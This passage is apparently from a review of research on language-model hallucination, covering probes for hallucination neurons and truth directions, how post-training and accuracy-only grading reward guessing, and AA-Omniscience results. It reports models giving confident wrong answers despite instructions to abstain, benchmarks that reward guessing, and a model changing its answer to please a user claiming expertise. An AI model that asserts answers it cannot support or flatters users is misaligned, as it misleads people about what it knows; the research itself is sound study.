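The classifiers trained on the finished assistants also detected errors in the corresponding base models. All six had an AUROC clearly above 0.5, and those for the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. The signal therefore probably dates from pretraining, although post-training could still have changed how later layers respond to it.

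### Attempts to replicate H-Neurons

Two groups retested these claims in 2026. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the procedure with small changes on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. Two to nine neurons were enough to predict errors, with an AUROC ranging from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones.

But of 22 neurons that the classifier selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had activations that closely followed those of neurons it had not selected, so the selected neurons were not special. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one almost arbitrarily. Retraining on a resampled version of the same data often gave a different set, and no neuron was selected for all three question collections. Classifiers trained on one collection still worked to some extent on the others, which is consistent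 with many neurons sharing the signal.

If the neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have reduced errors, but accuracy fell slightly instead. On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons from the same layers were switched off. On biomedical questions, MedGemma's fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues take the drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so greater caution may explain part of the drop, and general damage to the model may explain the rest.

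Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six subject areas for each of five models. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on, but only 0.563 in a different one. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in neurons. But their tests included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is often a failure of judgment rather than an invented fact. The low score across areas is therefore good evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence against a shared signal for failed recall.

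### HalluSAE and sparse features

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for signs of hallucination in the features of sparse autoencoders instead of in neurons. They used Gemma 2 9B and autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. At each layer they computed what they call an energy:

energy = |features of this answer − average features of factual answers|²

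The gap in energy between false and factual answers was negligible in early layers, grew in the middle layers and rose sharply in late ones. Chen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, like water freezing. A more ordinary explanation is that factual answers are by construction close to their own average, and a model's vectors usually get longer in later layers, which stretches all distances. A widening gap therefore need not mean that the model suddenly switches into a different state.

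HalluSAE then picks the features that push hardest towards the wrong answer, using

push = s × d · (u_wrong − u_right)

where s is the feature's activation, d its direction, and u_wrong and u_right the output vectors of the two answers. It keeps the 100 features with the largest average push and trains a probe on them. Chen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and on TriviaQA.

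The paper describes the selected features as causes of hallucination, but the formula measures only their direct contribution to the output. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, a feature for Sydney gets a high score, even though that feature is useful in other sentences. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem. To show that the features cause hallucinations, researchers would have to remove them and check whether the right answers return. The results also come from a single model.

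### An invented page element, predicted in advance

Models can also invent actions when they operate a web browser. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites. At every step the prompt listed the available actions, and the model had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, and these often involved a search box that the page did not have.

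A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these inventions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model was already committed to the invented action. The probe might instead be detecting what makes a page difficult, such as a task that calls for a search on a page without a search box. It would then predict the error without detecting any decision.

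Steering gives stronger evidence. It used a probe direction from the point where the model begins to specify the page element, and it corrected 85% of the invented actions while spoiling 7% of the valid ones. If these rates held for 1,000 typical actions, steering would fix about 277 of 326 invented actions and create about 47 new ones, reducing the error rate from 33% to roughly 10%.

Most of this benefit disappeared when the same list of actions appeared in a different text format, so the direction depends heavily on formatting. Attempts to find the parts of the model responsible for the inventions were even less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the inventions, and features from an existing sparse autoencoder had no clear connection to the errors.

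Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which part of it. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element and could have copied it from its record of past actions. Patching works best on two prompts that differ in only one respect, but two steps on a live website always differ in more than one.

### Truth directions

Some researchers have proposed that models represent truth as a direction in their activations. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could separate true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one subject worked on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier that used only the statements' wording. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the classifier was 49% accurate. That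 gap is hard to explain unless true statements on the two subjects have something in common in the model's activations.

The results were very different in another transfer test, where probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another were tested on statements that one is smaller. They were right 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. A probe would fail this way if it had learned to check whether the bigger number comes first, because it would correctly accept "sixty is larger than fifty" but also wrongly accept "sixty is smaller than fifty."

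*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe could almost perfectly judge statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe got nearly every statement containing "not" wrong. It may have been detecting whether the city and country belong together, which "not" doesn't change. In the middle layers, the probes worked for both kinds of statement. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, probes could detect truth only in later layers. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the truth directions, so a result from one layer and one prompt may not hold for others.

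In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth directions generalize, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all kinds of examples did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind doesn't find it.

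But the model may not use that general direction. Steering along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly found that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering with them did not correct the answers.

### Truth, familiarity or uncertainty

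Most work on truth directions gives a model finished statements to read, but to catch hallucinations, a probe has to work on answers that the model produces itself. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that simple probes could detect hallucinations in the middle and later layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) showed that probes could predict errors in Qwen3 models before the answer began, but these probes did not carry over reliably to very different questions.

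Correct answers differ from wrong ones in superficial ways, such as length, and a probe can rely on these clues. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove them. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to tell whether the word correctly described the answer. They paired each word with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could help the probe. They trained it only on TriviaQA and tested it on two other question collections, including PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects.

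| Model | Training method | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The balanced probes usually carried over better, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 still ranks a correct answer as more suspicious than a wrong one 30% of the time. Balancing also leaves a shortcut open to the probes in the table, which are small neural networks and can combine two clues. If correct answers tend to be short, such a probe can learn to accept short answers paired with "True" and long answers paired with "False". A linear probe can't combine the clues this way, so its results are better evidence that the model itself compares the answer with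 the word. The best linear method scored between 0.56 and 0.71 across the same tests.

Such probes also detect more in some models than in others. Kazei compared probes for correctness with predictions based on the question's text. On PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B did 21 to 25 percentage points better than the text-based predictions, and it kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing when applied to a different question set. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage mostly disappeared. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B did barely better than Qwen3-1.7B.

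A detector doesn't need the vectors of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had a second model read answers based on supplied documents, and found that probes on this reader's vectors could detect unsupported claims. A probe trained on one reader could not be applied to another, because their vectors are organized differently. The signal must come from the text and the reader's representation of it, since the reader has no access to any internal signal of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer.

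*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate truth from recall. It argues that a model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. The model reaches this false answer in much the same way as a correct one, whereas a wrong answer about an unknown person has no such association behind it. Probes should detect both errors if they measure truth, but miss the Chicago error if they measure recall.

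Researchers sorted the errors of Llama 3 8B by stopping attention heads from reading the subject's name and measuring how much the predicted answer changed. They called an error "associated" if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and "unassociated" otherwise. Detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Detectors also did poorly on questions about similar scientists, where models likewise followed a wrong association.

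Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting by definition makes associated errors resemble correct answers in one respect. They also found similarities that it did not guarantee. For example, the vectors at the subject's name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% shorter for unassociated errors.

This suggests that many successful detectors pick up on whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Detecting this is useful because 84% of the errors in this test were unassociated. But associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, making up about 29% of errors in the group with the most Wikipedia readers, compared with roughly 1% in the group with the fewest.

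The H-Neurons procedure probably has the same bias. It compares questions that a model always gets right with questions that it always gets wrong, but the wrong answers can differ. A model that gives ten different birthdays for the same person would count as always wrong, so the classifier could be detecting uncertainty rather than falsehood. A better test of truth would use false answers that a model repeats every time, such as popular misconceptions.

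The distinction also affects how well a model can learn to decline to answer. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse unassociated errors while still giving its correct answers, it refused 82% of those errors in testing. When they used the same approach for associated errors, the model refused only 33%.

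## How later training and grading turn uncertainty into assertion

A base model's probabilities can measure its uncertainty fairly well, but a user sees only the generated text. Post-training can make those probabilities less accurate. Developers then compare the assistants on tests that mostly give no credit for "I don't know".

### A calibrated model still prints one answer

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. A language model is calibrated in the same sense if about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. This requirement is stricter than the one in the lower bound for base models, which applies at only a single threshold.

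Suppose a base model has partly stored someone's birthday, and gives 3 October a probability of 40% and twelve other dates 5% each. If these figures match how often such dates turn out to be right, the model is perfectly calibrated. But the software prints one date, picked in proportion to the probabilities, and the chance that it is the right one is

0.40 × 0.40 + 12 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.19

The user gets a wrong date 81% of the time, and the date looks the same whether the model assigned it a probability of 40% or 5%. This is like a forecaster who estimates a 30% chance of rain, draws lots, and announces either "rain" or "dry".

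The model could state its confidence in words, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this can sound unnatural: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A vaguer answer is often better. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct for Kalai's birthday, while the three exact dates DeepSeek-V3 gave were all wrong.

### What post-training changes

Post-training teaches a model to respond to a request directly and completely, in the tone of a helpful assistant. Part of this training rewards responses that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. A rater who doesn't know someone's birthday can't tell that a date is wrong, but can easily see that "I don't know" doesn't answer the question.

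Reinforcement learning can also spoil calibration when the scorer has the correct answer to every question. Suppose the model with the 40% date gets one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong one. Picking dates in proportion to their probabilities scores 0.19 points on average. Always answering "3 October" scores 0.40, the highest possible average. Training therefore pushes the model's probability for that date from 40% towards 100%, although the date is still right only 40% of the time.

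This change more than doubles the number of correct answers, but the model's probability no longer shows how uncertain the answer is. Asking the same question three times now produces the same date each time, so the user also loses the warning that differing answers would have given.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and how often that answer was right rose from under 1 percentage point to about 7. These measurements concern the probability of a single letter, A to D, in an old model, so they don't show how well a current assistant chooses between answering and abstaining.

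Kalai and colleagues propose measuring that choice directly. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if, whatever confidence threshold it is given, it answers only when its confidence is above that threshold. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's correct and wrong answers at different thresholds, without seeing its probabilities.

Post-training also removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which a base model copies from its training text. Raters can recognize many of these errors, but they can't recognize a wrong birthday.

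### Training on facts the model doesn't know

The example responses that developers use in post-training can themselves contain facts that the base model never stored. Training on such a response rewards the model for stating something it has no grounds for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" (Gekhman et al., 2024) reports fine-tuning a model on factual questions and answers, with no documents to consult. The researchers first tested which answers the model already knew, then varied the share of training examples that contained unknown ones. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly, even though the test measured its use of knowledge it already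 had.

The damage therefore comes late in training, and Kalai and colleagues, summarizing the same experiments, note that hallucination can fall before it rises. Stopping fine-tuning before the model has learned the unfamiliar facts should avoid much of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get their facts mostly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

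*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two explanations that later studies offer for the rise in errors. The first is that a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates how its fine-tuning data answered other unfamiliar questions. If the data always gave a definite answer, the model does too, and data that answered "I don't know" should teach it to abstain. The second is that learning a new answer makes that answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

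*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) provides good evidence that training a model on new facts can cause errors about similar things it learned earlier. When a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, it began making errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented place was called "Loc_fcfb42", these errors did not appear, even with many new facts. Both versions train the model to state a fact absent from its earlier training, so a tendency to guess can't explain the difference. More likely, the model represents Bergadena much as it represents real cities, so changing the weights for one changes the answers for the others.

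The same study describes two ways to limit the damage. Freezing some groups of weights preserves old facts while the model learns a new task, but also keeps the model from learning new facts. Self-distillation, which trains a model partly on its own earlier outputs, let the model learn the new facts and keep the old ones.

Mixing old facts back into the training data works less well. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that this only partly protected what a model had learned about individuals in pretraining. Fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged that knowledge, while the model learned the new facts much more slowly. The model had started making overconfident wrong predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as it acquired its first knowledge, and further training had to overcome these predictions before the model could store anything new.

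Most of this research measures how learning new facts interferes with those a model learned earlier. It gives less insight into why a finished assistant guesses at a fact it never stored, which grading helps explain.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

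Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 questions on a test of 1,000. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 right and 360 wrong. The second model's accuracy is 64%, compared with 60% for the first, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard despite its 360 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues would subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

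p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and at exactly 75% it makes no difference.

The two models would then score as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
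| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 600 | 280 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600 | −440 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 600 | −2,600 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (a science test), SWE-bench (which checks whether a model's software fixes work) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions). The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a "fair" response containing a hallucination.

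"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more hallucination tests would probably help little, because a model that does well on them by abstaining would lose points on all the other benchmarks. The paper proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the established benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions to the model. If the penalty is unstated, a developer has to choose one level of caution, and a model that suits one test will be too bold or too timid for another. A model that is told the threshold can adjust to it, so a single model could perform best at every threshold. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

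The formula shows what the scores reward, but not how much of the guessing in real assistants comes from optimizing for them. Kalai and colleagues write only that optimizing for such benchmarks "may" foster hallucinations.

They also acknowledge that the remedy has limits. The right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which differs between a quiz and a medical question, so any threshold on a general test is somewhat arbitrary. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" treats a date that is off by one day like one that is off by a century, and a long biography with one false sentence like one that is false throughout. A model can also express doubt in ways that fit none of these categories, such as leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant.

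A more serious difficulty is that a model can respond to a threshold only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. A penalty can stop a model from guessing when it has little information about the answer, but it does much less to prevent false answers that the model recalls as strongly as facts, such as the "associated" errors that a model seldom learned to refuse.

### How often current models guess

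The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each question has one short answer. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

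If a model gives c correct, i incorrect and p partly correct answers and abstains a times, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it can be high even for a model that is rarely wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%.

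Only 3 of the 36 models in the first test, in November 2025, had a net score above zero. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a weakness of the measure, but every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table breaks down the net scores of some models. The "wrong" and "neither" columns are derived from the published scores, and "neither" combines abstentions with partly correct answers.

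| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 took a revised test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so its lead over the earlier models is probably larger than the table suggests. It gives far fewer wrong answers than they did, but mainly because it gets more questions right. On the questions it doesn't get right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, despite the instruction to abstain.

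Abstention was rare in the models that came just before it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 abstained on 6.6% of the questions. Claude Opus 5 abstained on 12.2%.

Whether Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 depends on the scoring rule. The newer model gave 1.8 percentage points more correct answers and about 1.8 points more wrong ones, so its accuracy was higher but its net score was level with Fable 5's. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5 would have scored about −0.6 and Fable 5.1 about −4.2.

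Some current models rarely guess. Gemini 4 Carbon on a medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon on a high one both have a hallucination rate of 4%. Such a model abstains or answers partly on nearly all the questions it can't answer correctly, and gives a wrong answer to at most 4 questions in 100. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can have a low rate while answering few questions correctly, so the rate is most useful when read alongside accuracy. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

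These figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, which raises the number of errors. But few users tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and without that instruction models may guess more.

Leaderboards have begun to adopt part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. In the general ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucinations on it another 5%. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model from the earlier example that knows 600 answers and abstains on the rest gets 6 + 5 = 11 points out of 15, while the model that guesses gets 6.4 + 0 = 6.4. Wild guessing therefore lowers a model's score on that test, although 85% of the ranking comes from other tests.

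Other tests have changed too. One of the company's specialized rankings uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and lets models decline to answer. A test of legal work now gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

### What search adds

Web search can make a chatbot's answers more accurate, but hallucinations persist, as *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay on AI and misinformation, observes.

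One reason is that a model often has to decide whether to search. This is nearly the same decision as whether to abstain, and a badly calibrated model gets both wrong in the same cases. It may search for things it knows and answer from memory when it should search. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since it can't look up an acronym properly without understanding the context.

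In their results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions and left about 62% unanswered or partly answered. If an assistant searched only in those unanswered or partly answered cases, search could help Haiku with up to 62 questions in 100. It could help GPT-5 on its high setting with only about 12, because GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 49. A real assistant may search before it tries to answer, which would reduce this difference.

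### Why readers accept fluent answers

Readers could catch many of these errors by checking, but a chatbot's conversational style makes them less likely to do so. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgment. Sundar suggests that an answer also seems tailored to the user because it responds so specifically to the question. Giving people a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

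If a conversational style has the same effect on the people who rate responses for post-training, it will also earn false answers higher ratings.
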